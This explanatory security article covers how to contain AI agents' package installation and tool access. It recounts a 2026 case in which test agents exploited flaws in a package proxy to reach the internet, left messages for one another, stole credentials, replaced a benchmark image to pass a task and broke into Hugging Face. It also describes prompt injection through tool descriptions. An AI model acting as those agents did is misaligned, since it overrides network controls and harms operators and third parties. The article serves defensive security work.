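# Securing package installation and tool access for autonomous AI agents against zero-day vulnerabilities

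## How agents install software and why unknown flaws matter

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or calling other services. Companies and research laboratories use agents to write, run and test code. Most of that work depends on software packages, which are bundles of code that other people publish and maintain. An agent that can install packages gets much more done, but it is also harder to contain, because every package and every server that delivers packages has flaws, some of which nobody has found yet. Whoever runs the agent has to decide what it may install and contact, and judge whether that access is safe.

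### Why agents have permission to install packages

The language model at the centre of an agent produces only text. A program called the agent harness runs the model's commands, returns the results and enforces permissions. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, describe this exchange as a loop in which the model receives the output of each command and produces the next one. If the compiler reports an error, the agent changes the code and compiles again without waiting for a person. The definition of an agent in Chu (2026), *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, also includes keeping information from one turn to the next and planning sequences of actions towards a goal.

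Agents working in this loop need permission to install packages because code from someone else's project usually will not run without the libraries it uses, and a research task may call for a library that nobody foresaw. Vyskočil and colleagues count installing dependencies among the main benefits of coding agents, since the user no longer has to do it. They also consider having a person approve each command as a precaution. They write that this works but demands constant attention and slows the agent to roughly the pace of a chatbot, and they expect most developers to eventually give in and allow everything.

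An operator who knows the tasks in advance can install the necessary packages beforehand and turn off package installation for the agents. Laboratories often run too many different tasks to do this. OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 security incident describes a research environment that gave agents a command line, Python, a browser and package installation, with tighter settings for some workloads than for others.

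### One installation, step by step

Suppose an agent has to read measurements from an unfamiliar file format, and the model proposes a library that can read it. The harness then runs a package manager, a program that installs software (pip for Python, npm for JavaScript).

The package manager first chooses which version of the named package to install. It looks up the available versions in a package registry, a public or private store of packages such as PyPI, npm or RubyGems. If the command or a lock file (a project's record of exact versions) specifies a version, the package manager uses that one. Otherwise it normally picks the newest version that is compatible with the machine and the other packages. If the model gets the name slightly wrong, the package manager will install whatever somebody has published under the wrong name.

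The package manager then fetches the files and their dependencies. Each package lists the other packages it needs, and the package manager looks those up in the same way, then their dependencies in turn. A request for one library can bring in dozens of packages, most of which neither the model nor the person who set the task has chosen. The package manager can compare each file with a recorded fingerprint, or hash. A match proves that the file has not changed since someone recorded the hash, but not that the code was harmless at that point.

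An install script is code inside a package that runs automatically during installation. There are good reasons to include one, such as compiling a component for a particular processor. An npm package can declare commands to run before or after installation. A Python package that arrives as source code runs its build code on the installing machine, while the pre-built format, called a wheel, skips that step. This code runs with the rights of the account that started the installation, in this case the agent's, so it can read the same files and use the same network connections and keys as the agent. Vyskočil and colleagues point out that a coding agent on a personal laptop has all the access of the person who started it, including saved logins.

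When the agent's program later loads the library, the library's code runs again with those rights. An attacker with a malicious package in the chain can therefore run code either during installation or when the library loads, and disabling install scripts prevents only the first.

### Why a proxy stands between the machines and the registries

Many organisations use a package proxy, an internal server that fetches packages from public registries and keeps copies, so that other machines don't each need a route to the internet. An agent's code runs in a sandbox, an environment meant to limit what that code can read, change and contact. With a proxy in place, the sandbox needs to reach only the proxy, so its outbound allowlist, the list of destinations it may contact, can be very short. The stored copies also let work continue when a public registry is down, and security staff can set rules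 and see who installed what in one place. OpenAI cited less direct external access and better reliability as reasons for its own arrangement.

The drawback is that the proxy accepts requests from a sandbox that the operator does not trust, and it has the internet access that the sandbox lacks. Even an allowlist with a single entry is only as strict as the software behind that entry.

### Terms for flaws and for access

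A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw unknown to the software's maker, so no patch exists when someone first exploits it. It is like a door lock that burglars have learned to open with a sharp knock before the manufacturer knows about the defect.

A reported flaw usually receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies it in a public catalogue so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. For example, CVE-2026-124251 is a flaw in an add-on that more than 40,000 WordPress websites use. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker can exploit it and how much damage that would cause. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet take over a mail server scores close to 10, while one that lets somebody already at the keyboard see a few file names scores low.

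CVE and CVSS cover only flaws that someone has reported, so a scanner that compares installed versions with the CVE catalogue cannot flag a zero-day. The CVSS base score also does not account for where the software is deployed. For an agent's operator, a medium-severity flaw in the package proxy may matter more than a critical flaw in a program the agent cannot reach.

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is a flaw that lets a caller make a server send requests to destinations the caller chooses. For example, if a chat service shows previews of links, a user could submit the address of the company's internal payroll page, and the server, which is inside the company network, would fetch it for them. Software that fetches things for others, such as a package proxy, is naturally exposed to this flaw. The server can prevent it by checking every destination against a fixed list before sending a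 request.

Credential scope is the set of systems that a password, key or token gives access to and the actions it allows there. A hotel guest's key card opens one room and the gym, while a housekeeper's opens the whole floor. The scope of a credential determines how far damage can spread when an agent or an intruder gets hold of it.

### Two directions of harm

An agent can cause harm by exploiting a component to exceed its limits, even without a malicious user. Agents are useful because they try something, read the error and try something else, but they can treat a network rule that blocks a download as one more error to work around. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 agents OpenAI was testing reached the internet through a zero-day in the company's package proxy, JFrog's Artifactory, and that JFrog has since fixed the flaw.

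How readily a model does this varies. OpenAI later built test tasks with decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, attacked them in none. That is a real improvement if one accepts a company's test of its own product, but OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Astra is also much better than Sol at breaking into systems, so a rare lapse would do more damage.

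An attacker can also use a component to take over the agent, through either code or text. A flawed or malicious package runs with the agent's rights. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads as part of its work, and the model follows them. Chu gives the example of a malicious tool server, a service that offers an agent extra functions, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, and the agent hands over sensitive data while it appears to use a normal service. A hostile document can also alter an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later.

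Models have become much better at resisting such instructions. OpenAI reports that resistance to injections in third-party content rose from 96.23% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% with Astra, measured against its own automated attacker. The remaining 0.21% is about one successful attack in 480. Agents that read web pages and package documentation all day give attackers many attempts. If those attempts were independent, which they are not quite, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 tries.

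The two directions can occur in one event, since an attacker who controls an agent also controls its skill at finding flaws. Vyskočil and colleagues therefore do not separate them. They treat the model, any instructions injected into it and all the code it produces as untrusted, and rely on the operating system and the isolation around the agent. This is the sensible starting point for an operator, but it makes security depend entirely on how well that outer layer withstands a capable model.

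### How well current models find unknown flaws

In September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability. OpenAI defines this level as the ability, given suitable tools and access, to find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human direction. OpenAI reported that during a benchmark of 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Astra found and used two more flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also built a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine.

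Outside testing gives a more mixed picture. The security company Irregular set the models against real software and hardware with no planted flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on the easy tasks rises from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for Astra, on medium tasks from 15% to 30%, and on hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved a task in the top category, "Elite". Some of the tasks can be solved with known flaws, so these figures are not a pure measure of zero-day discovery. (That Astra did better on hard tasks than on medium ones suggests that the grading is approximate.)

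The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested several on Zero Energy, a simulation of a fictional research company's whole network. The network has strong security controls and, unlike an earlier simulation, no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved it in none. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours.

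Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's many caveats. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards. No security team was watching the network, one of the Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal services from the start. The result still shows that these models can work out a route that no one prepared for them. It is weaker evidence about zero-days, because a route through a network can also rely on weak settings and flaws that already have a patch.

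Many sandboxes rely on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes an automated search that validated 948 kernel flaws in a single run and generated patches for them. The model usage cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. All 948 are local privilege escalations, which let a program already running on the machine with ordinary rights, such as an agent in a sandbox, gain full control. They may not all work from a tightly restricted sandbox, since a good one blocks many of the kernel functions that exploits need.

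This ability is also spreading beyond the laboratories. In *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes finding the WordPress flaw mentioned above in six hours with two free AI models. Peter Haigh of the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted by Help Net Security, expects openly downloadable models to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027.

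### Why patching cannot be the only defence

The NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours rather than days. This is good advice, and the same models help them follow it. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote in November that "fixes are now coming in faster than the new reports", which he said "sounds lovely if true", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*. In the long run, widely used software may well have fewer flaws because they are easier to find.

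Patching does not protect an operator who has to run an agent before a fix is available. A patch can exist only after someone has found the flaw and told the maker, and an agent may be the first to find it. The maker then has to write and release the fix, and the operator has to install it. Attackers can use that interval, because a disclosed flaw is easier to exploit than an undiscovered one. OpenAI reports that Astra, in a configuration with fewer restrictions than the public one, scored 100% on a benchmark of building exploits from known vulnerabilities. The growing number of disclosures adds to the delay. Google's threat analysts, cited by ITPro, found that monthly vulnerability disclosures more than doubled between the start of 2026 and October.

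An operator who installs every new package version immediately gets security fixes early, but also risks installing the occasional malicious release before it is caught. Vyskočil and colleagues warn of dependencies that were trustworthy for years and then turned malicious in a minor upgrade.

Some weaknesses have no patch because they are not coding errors. A key that opens too many systems and a proxy with more internet access than it needs both work as designed. Haigh's first recommendation is therefore to reduce the opportunities open to any capable attacker, human or AI-assisted. He advises organisations to cut unnecessary exposure to the internet, track what remains exposed and who owns it, and replace or take offline any internet-facing system that they cannot scan, patch or monitor.

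## Listing everything the agent can reach

To reduce what an agent can attack, an operator first needs to list everything the agent can reach. The sandbox's outbound allowlist is only the start of that list, because every permitted service runs on a machine with its own network connections. In *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026), GitLab's researchers observe that people usually judge an allowlist entry by what data could leave through it. They argue that an operator should also ask what the agent could contact from that service if it took it over.

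### Direct and indirect reach

An agent's direct reach is everything its sandbox can contact without going through another service. Its indirect reach is everything it could contact by taking over a service it is allowed to use. Indirect reach can be much larger, because that service may have access to many systems the sandbox can't contact directly.

An agent can sometimes use a service's connections without fully taking over the service, for example through a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw, though it may then be limited to certain kinds of request. The operator should still assume a full takeover when drawing up the list, since nobody knows in advance which flaws a service has.

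A list of everything the agent can reach is useful against zero-days because compiling it requires knowing only which machines can contact which. An operator can use it to work out what a flaw in the package proxy would expose before anyone has found such a flaw.

### How to draw up the list

The first step is to list everything the sandbox can contact, which usually includes more than the allowlist. The sandbox may use a DNS server to look up internet addresses and a collector to receive logs and usage data. A cloud machine often also has a metadata service, which supplies its settings and login credentials. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, all of these belong in the threat model of any AI sandbox. The article mentions that the security company Check Point found a channel in an OpenAI sandbox that could carry data in and out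 without the data appearing in the user's conversation. Check Point reported it privately, OpenAI fixed it on 20 February 2026, and there was no evidence of abuse.

The operator then takes each entry, assumes the agent completely controls that machine, and adds everything the network allows the machine to contact, which may be far more than the service normally uses. For example, a package proxy may fetch from only three registries but be able to connect to any internet address. Firewall rules are a better guide to what the machine can reach than the product's documentation, and a test connection from the machine itself is better still.

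The operator starts with R₀, the set of destinations the sandbox can contact. Each round then forms Rₙ₊₁ by adding to Rₙ everything that any member of Rₙ can contact. The operator stops when a round adds nothing new, so that Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ. R₀ is the direct reach, and everything added in later rounds is the indirect reach. The public internet counts as a single entry because nobody can list everything behind it.

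Suppose a laboratory lets its agents contact four services: a package proxy, a web cache that fetches pages for them, a server that stores the laboratory's code, and a tool server connected to its issue tracker.

| Round | New entries | Contacted from |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Package proxy, web cache, code server, tool server | The sandbox |
| 1 | Public internet, package storage, login server, build machines, issue tracker | The four permitted services |
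| 2 | Production cloud account, mail server, staff directory | Build machines, issue tracker, login server |
| 3 | Customer database | Production cloud account |
| 4 | None | |

In this invented laboratory, the agents' allowlist has four entries, but the finished list of everything they can reach has thirteen. One of the thirteen is a customer database that nobody there would have associated with the agents.

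In a large organisation, the list can grow to include nearly everything, which makes it little help in deciding what to fix. It becomes more useful if the operator also records how many takeovers each entry requires, because important systems that can be reached in few takeovers deserve attention first. In the example, the agent could reach the public internet by taking over either the proxy or the web cache. To reach the customer database, it would have to take over the code server, a build machine and the production account.

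The list also goes out of date. OpenAI warns that production environments change rapidly, and that gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. The operator therefore has to repeat the procedure whenever a permitted service moves to another machine or gains a new connection.

### How OpenAI's agents got from the sandbox to the internet

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI trained and tested models in containers, which are isolated compartments for running programs. The containers were not supposed to connect to the internet directly. They could get packages from an internal installation of JFrog's Artifactory, the package proxy, and some could also fetch web pages through a service called WebCache. The list of what they could reach directly was therefore very short. But Artifactory had an internet connection for fetching packages, so one round of the procedure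 above would have added the public internet to the list.

On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online documents the agent could not open. The agent tried and failed to fetch them through SSRF in Artifactory, the package proxy, but wrote a file to the proxy while trying. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and Artifactory became an improvised message board. They did not need to exploit a flaw to do this, because the login OpenAI had given all of them for downloading packages also let them write files.

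The first successful SSRF request went through Artifactory on 26 May at 18:24 UTC. Artifactory let its caller choose the destination, so from then on agents could use it to fetch material from outside. OpenAI dates the first request to an "arbitrary" destination to 4 June, but its 26 May entry already mentions arbitrary external hosts, and OpenAI does not explain the difference. On 12 June, an agent got Artifactory to send a request to one of its own internal interfaces. Software often trusts requests from its own machine more than requests from elsewhere, so a service's internal interfaces also belong on the list of what the agent can reach.

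Also on 26 May, agents with access to WebCache found a route that didn't require a flaw in OpenAI's software. They used login tokens that other people had left exposed online to set up a small relay program on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, datasets and applications. OpenAI found no evidence linking this episode to the later intrusion. The episode is still relevant to the list because an agent may be able to reach the whole internet through any permitted website that runs programs for its users.

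On 26 June at 20:15 UTC, agents obtained administrator access to Artifactory through a privilege escalation flaw in how it renewed access tokens. Artifactory accepted tokens with invalid signatures and trusted the rights stated in them. The fix is to verify the signature before issuing a new token. GitLab gives this flaw a CVSS score of 8.8. Within three days the agents, which had been using the proxy's internet connection, controlled the proxy and were running their own commands inside it.

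OpenAI continued the tests after an alert on 27 June, and the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory on 4 July. Investigating staff found the unauthorised accounts and took the proxy offline. A rebuilt proxy came online on 6 July at 01:16 UTC. By then, OpenAI had blocked the vulnerable token route, removed the shared login from new workloads and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed that afternoon.

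OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, 46 hours and 50 minutes after the rebuilt proxy came online, an agent reached a public bug tracker on the internet. According to OpenAI, the agents had exploited another previously unknown flaw in Artifactory.

The rebuild had fixed the flaws OpenAI knew about but had not shortened the list of what the agent could reach. The sandbox could still contact the proxy, and the proxy the internet, so one more flaw was enough to let the agent reach the internet.

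An event on 9 July shows the difference between direct and indirect reach. An agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's outbound network controls still blocked the direct connection, but they did not cover connections made by the Artifactory proxy, which the agent then used to reach the internet.

### Reach inside the company

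The agents could also go from Artifactory further into OpenAI's systems. On 13 July they gained the ability to run code in the rebuilt proxy through unsafe deserialization, in which a program turns stored data back into working objects before checking that the data is safe. Artifactory used the description inside a package without checking it first. The remedy is to check such data before using it or to process it where it cannot run code.

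On 19 July, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to break out of Artifactory's container onto the machine running it, and then gained administrator rights over the surrounding cluster, a group of machines managed as one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. None of these systems was on an allowlist. A reach list for Artifactory would have had to include the machine it ran on, the cluster managing that machine and the store of secrets the cluster could open.

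For each service, the operator should list the machines that download from it as well as the systems it connects to. An agent that can change a package proxy's stored copies may be able to get its own code onto the machines that download them, even if the proxy never contacts those machines. In July, agents replaced the stored copy of a trusted container image, the template from which a container starts. They could do this because Artifactory interpreted the image's name one way when fetching it and another when storing it. Interpreting the name once and using the result for both steps fixes the flaw. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload had run the substituted image.

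The other omission is the connections between agents. OpenAI had intended to isolate its agents from one another, but all of them could read and write in the same place. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI. Their researchers found that roughly 700 supposedly isolated agents had communicated and pursued goals that they could not have achieved individually. The list should therefore also record any service that one agent can write to and another can read, because it connects the two.

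Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, attributes the incident to bad design and calls it a classic failure of isolation, since every agent could reach a shared component with network access. He points out that modern browsers already assume an attacker will eventually get out of the sandbox. OpenAI writes that its controls balanced security and usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

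Horatau is right about the design, because anyone could see that a service with internet access was within the agents' reach without predicting a particular flaw. But he understates how unusual the agents' part was. They found several unknown flaws in Artifactory within seven weeks, even though it is a commercial product whose source code is not public and they had no security advisory to work from. An operator in 2025 could reasonably have considered that very unlikely, but an operator after July 2026 cannot. OpenAI now prohibits both direct and indirect ("transitive") internet access for its high-risk workloads.

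### What happened at Hugging Face

Once on the internet, the agents looked for solutions to their cybersecurity tests and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. As a base, they took over a publicly accessible application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. They also found 14 Hugging Face login tokens in a public dataset. The agents had two ways into Hugging Face's dataset-processing system, because it trusted content that users uploaded. A dataset could point to files on the server itself, and a template in its configuration could run code. By OpenAI's account, the agents ran code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took less than 13 hours to get from a single process to administrator access on several clusters. According to OpenAI's summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the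 only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the tests. By the time Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had closed the vulnerable paths and revoked the affected credentials, but it did not know whose agents had attacked it. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own.

### Half an hour or six weeks

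Published accounts differ widely on how long the agents needed. GitLab, citing Hugging Face and OpenAI, places the proxy compromise "inside roughly the first half hour of the sandbox test". In OpenAI's table of events, administrator access came a month after the first relayed request, and renewed internet access came six weeks after that request, on 8 July.

GitLab counts time from the start of a test, while OpenAI's table covers everything that happened in the proxy, across many training and test runs and more than one model. An agent that starts a run late in such a series can use what earlier agents left behind. By 26 June, agents were explicitly sharing the SSRF method on the message board. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which bases its timeline on a talk by OpenAI, adds that the company began training a new, "highly persistent" model on 11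 June, and that this model could benefit from its predecessors' messages.

Half an hour is therefore plausible as the time one group of agents needed within one run, but not as the time needed to develop the whole attack from nothing. GitLab gives no clock times and does not identify the run, so nobody can match its figure to a line in OpenAI's table. GitLab also presents the SSRF flaw and the token flaw as two parts of a single escape, but OpenAI dates the first uses of the two flaws a month apart and had blocked the token route before the agents escaped again in July.

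GitLab published its article on 12 August, two weeks before OpenAI's table appeared. The May date was already public because OpenAI researchers had given it at the Black Hat security conference a week earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

Hugging Face's timeline, in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), starts later still. It runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, about four and a half days. Hugging Face worked from its own logs and from records it recovered from the agents' outside base, so it could not see the earlier weeks inside OpenAI. The two companies' timelines also differ where they overlap. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says the agents were running commands with full rights on the outside base from 04:01 UTC on 9 July, while OpenAI puts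 the first confirmed instance at 11:34.

Half an hour is the safer assumption for an operator planning how quickly someone must be able to stop a run, because later agents may start with a method that already works. The six weeks are a better measure of how much time OpenAI had to notice that its agents could get out through the proxy.

### The risk from an allowlist of four services

The example laboratory's allowlist had four services. Suppose that each has a 5% chance of holding a flaw that the agent can find and exploit. The 5% is an invented figure, chosen only to show the calculation. Each service then has a 95% chance of holding no such flaw. If the chances are independent, the chance that all four are free of one is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The chance that at least one service has an exploitable flaw is

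1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%.

If each of ten services independently carries a 5% risk, the total risk is about 40%. An operator who approves each new service because 5% seems acceptable can end up with a total risk they would never have approved.

The result depends heavily on the invented number. A 1% chance per service gives a total of about 4% for four services, while a 20% chance gives about 59%. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, concludes from the July incident that the best models, without additional guardrails, will find an exploit if there is one. That would justify a high figure for complex software, but he is generalising from a case in which the agents succeeded. In Irregular's tests, described above, even GPT-6 Astra failed at most of the hard tasks. The true figure also depends on how many agents are trying and how long they have.

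Fixing one flaw does not eliminate a service's risk either. OpenAI repaired Artifactory on 6 July, and its agents got through it again within two days. Willison points out that JFrog's release notes for a later version list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI staff. After a flaw is discovered, an operator should probably raise the risk estimate for that product, at least until someone has examined it thoroughly.

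Independence is also a simplification, because four services that share an operating system or login component may share a flaw. In the extreme case, either all four have the flaw or none does, and the chance that at least one is vulnerable falls from 19% to 5%. But the chance that the agent could take over all four is then also 5%, compared with 0.05⁴, or about one in 160,000, if the flaws are independent.

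The 19% figure counts all four services equally, but according to the reach list, only the package proxy and the web cache connect directly to the public internet. The chance that the agent can get out by taking over at least one of these two is 1 − 0.95², just under 10%. If the laboratory filled the web cache in advance and disconnected it from the internet, only the proxy would still have a direct connection, and the chance would fall to 5%. The agent would still have all four services but could no longer request new web pages.

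To reach the customer database, the agent has to take over three systems in turn. If each has an independent 5% chance of an exploitable flaw, the same arithmetic puts the chance that this path is open at 0.05³, or one in 8,000. But at Hugging Face, some of the most damaging steps did not depend on a new software flaw. noze describes a single stolen credential that opened several internal clusters because a configuration error had given its account far too many rights. If a password stored on the example laboratory's code server also opens the build machines and the production account, the agent needs only one flaw to reach the customer database, and the chance rises to 5%.

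## Choosing and protecting the route by which packages arrive

The example laboratory supplies its agents with packages through a proxy. Other methods would also work, and some leave the agents with no package server to attack. The five main options range from an image with everything already installed to direct access to the public registries. An operator can choose different options for different workloads.

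### Supplying packages without a live connection

The least exposed option is to preinstall every package in the sandbox's starting image. This suits repetitive work, such as running the same tests on each new model. The agent can still write any code, but it can't add libraries from outside. Somebody has to rebuild the image whenever a task needs a new package, and an image built to cover every task becomes large and slow to start.

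In the example laboratory, this would remove the proxy and the package storage behind it from the list of what the agents can reach, reducing it from thirteen entries to eleven. The public internet stays on the list because of the web cache. A malicious package in the image would still run with the agent's rights in every sandbox started from that image, but it could contact only the services still on the list. The machine that builds the image is more exposed, since install scripts run there with a network connection. It should hold no credentials except the one it needs to store the finished image.

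A missing library can also be a safety problem. The agent that tried to break into OpenAI's proxy on 8 May needed files it could not get for its task, and an agent without a necessary package is in a similar position. The operator should give the agent a way to report the missing package and stop, and should not score that as a failure.

A fixed offline copy of a registry gives agents far more choice. The operator copies all or part of a registry on a given date, and the agents install from that copy. They can install libraries nobody expected them to need, as long as the copy includes them, and the same versions are available in every run. A complete copy of PyPI takes tens of terabytes, so most operators would copy only selected packages. They then have to include every dependency of those packages, or some installations will fail.

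The way the sandbox reads the copy determines what a flaw exposes. The package manager pip can install from a local folder, so the operator can attach the copy as a read-only disk and run no server. If a server is more convenient, a static web server is enough for Python packages, and it has much less code that could contain flaws than a full package proxy. An agent that took over the server would gain only a collection of public packages, provided the server can't contact anything else and no trusted machine installs from it. A separate machine that the agents can't reach should download updates and prepare each new copy.

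However, the copy lacks any security fix released since its date, and any malicious release that was in the registry that day stays in the copy until somebody removes it.

The third option is to open the network for a short setup phase and close it before the model takes over. During setup, the harness installs the packages listed in the project's lock file. This suits ordinary programming work because many projects already record their dependencies and the operator doesn't have to maintain a copy of the packages. If the agent later needs another library, it has to request a new setup.

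The model isn't running during setup, so it can't probe the registry. But the packages' install scripts run while the network is open and could send out anything in the sandbox, so private code and credentials should go in only after the network has closed. The operator also has to cut connections that are already open, because many firewalls block only new ones. The control that closes the network has to be outside the sandbox so that code inside can't reverse it.

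If an agent edits the project's dependency list or setup script in one session and the next session uses the edited version, the agent has chosen code that will run with a network connection. Setup should therefore use only versions of these files that a person has approved.

### Supplying packages during the run

A restricted package proxy lets an agent install almost any public package as the need arises. Open-ended research benefits most, because one result often determines which library the next step requires. But the operator has to configure and constantly patch a complicated server, and a flaw in that server can expose everything it can contact and every machine that installs from it.

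With direct access to public registries, an agent can do the same work and the operator has no proxy server to maintain, but the operator loses the proxy's stored copies and central record. The sandbox itself also needs a route to the outside. Registries accept uploads as well as downloads, so an agent that obtained somebody's publishing token could send data out or release a package publicly. If it found a flaw in the registry itself, it would endanger every user of that registry.

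Direct access is normally the most exposed option, but an unrestricted proxy can be worse. An agent on an isolated cloud machine that can contact only PyPI has to attack a public service that has dealt with hostile users for years to reach anything else. By contrast, OpenAI's agents could attack a server inside the company's research network that had its own internet connection and a route to stored credentials.

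A setup phase is a sensible default for agents that work on existing projects, as is an offline copy for research with less predictable needs. A live proxy is worth the risk only if agents regularly need packages that are too new or too varied for an offline copy to cover.

### Protecting a proxy that has to stay

GitLab advises treating an internal service as internet-facing if an untrusted workload can reach it. For a package proxy, this means assuming that every caller is hostile, even though they are all the company's own machines.

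Installers only download files, so GitLab recommends blocking the proxy's administrative, configuration and token-renewal routes. The operator can do this with a small gateway that checks each request before it reaches the proxy.

The gateway should permit only the few routes that installers need. A blocklist can easily miss a dangerous route, because a large product often offers the same function in several places. When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July, it blocked the token routes it knew to be vulnerable. On 9 July, agents used another route, in the web interface, to obtain tokens valid for a year. These tokens carried only anonymous rights, and OpenAI reports that later attempts to gain administrator rights failed.

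The gateway should also refuse every write request. OpenAI had restricted what agents could request from the rebuilt proxy, but the agents could still create folders in it, and from 8 July they used the folder names to leave one another messages.

Blocking routes does little against a flaw in the code that handles downloads. Artifactory supports dozens of package formats, and in July and August its maker, JFrog, published advisories for flaws in how it handles Terraform, Ansible, Cargo, Composer, CocoaPods, NuGet and Puppet packages, among others. The flaw that let agents run code in the proxy on 13 July was in the handling of Ruby packages. A laboratory whose agents write only Python can refuse all other formats at the gateway, which puts most of the format-handling code out of the agents' reach. The gateway has to interpret each address exactly as the proxy does, or it may approve a request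 that the proxy treats as something else.

Restricting the proxy's outbound traffic is probably the most valuable measure, because it limits the damage from flaws nobody has found yet. GitLab recommends allowing connections only to the registries that the proxy serves. That limit would have stopped the proxy from connecting to the public bug tracker that OpenAI's agents reached on 8 July, whichever flaw they used. A firewall outside the proxy has to enforce the limit, since an agent that controls the proxy can change its settings. The firewall should also block internal addresses, except the few that the proxy needs, such as its database.

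A registry may keep its index on one host and its files on another, so the list of registries may need to include both. Packages that download further parts from unlisted hosts during installation will fail to install. The product may also need adjusting. For example, Terraform repositories in Artifactory may now reject an external address until an administrator approves it, according to JFrog's release notes, *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*.

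An agent can get out through a permitted registry. Artifactory can fetch models and datasets from Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents set up their relay in May, so an operator who adds Hugging Face to the permitted registries may reopen that route.

Anonymous access, which lets callers use the proxy without logging in, should be off. It is off by default in Artifactory, and JFrog recommends against enabling it in production. According to the notice for version 7.161.15, several of the flaws that version fixes could together allow a critical attack if anonymous access is on.

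Disabling anonymous access does not guarantee that every caller has to log in. In August, JFrog disclosed a flaw that could make Artifactory issue an internal anonymous token even with the setting off. OpenAI's experience shows why material that anyone can read is dangerous after a break-in. On 19 July, agents running a different model found signing keys and related code that earlier activity had left in a part of the cache that required no login, and used them to regain administrator access.

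### Why a flaw in the image cache endangers other users

Agents that run untrusted code should not share a proxy with machines that the company trusts. The clearest reason is CVE-2026-66384, the flaw that OpenAI's agents used in July to replace a stored container image.

JFrog rates the flaw as medium and describes it as letting a logged-in user write data outside the intended cache path. That description is accurate but omits what can happen to the next user. If a build server had requested that image from the proxy and started it, the server would have run the agents' code with its own permissions and network connections, even if no agent could contact the server directly. The sandbox's firewall couldn't have prevented this, because the build server would have been making a routine request to the proxy.

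The agent at OpenAI had a narrower aim. It replaced an image belonging to CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. According to OpenAI, the purpose was to make the target machine in the agent's own test start from the replacement, so that the agent could run commands there and complete the task. Any other workload that used the same image name would also have received the replacement.

Artifactory has had other flaws of this kind. JFrog fixed a critical one in 2024, after a GitHub researcher reported it. In August 2026 it fixed another, which let callers without a login put untrusted content into the cache. Infosecurity Magazine describes two more, which Oligo Security reported on 25 June. These let anonymous or low-privileged users change the proxy's information about a package without changing the package itself.

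Package managers use this information to choose versions, and it often includes the fingerprints they check files against. A fingerprint that comes from the same proxy as the file is therefore weak protection, so it should come from a lock file or another record that agents can't change. Container tools can also request an image by its fingerprint instead of its name, and they then reject an image that doesn't match.

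Running two separate proxies removes the shared cache. One serves the agents, the other serves build servers, staff and production systems, and neither fetches from the other. Each needs its own storage, database, signing keys and administrator accounts. They should also run on separate machines, since OpenAI's agents broke out of Artifactory's container onto the host machine. With two proxies, the operator has to patch both and download popular packages twice.

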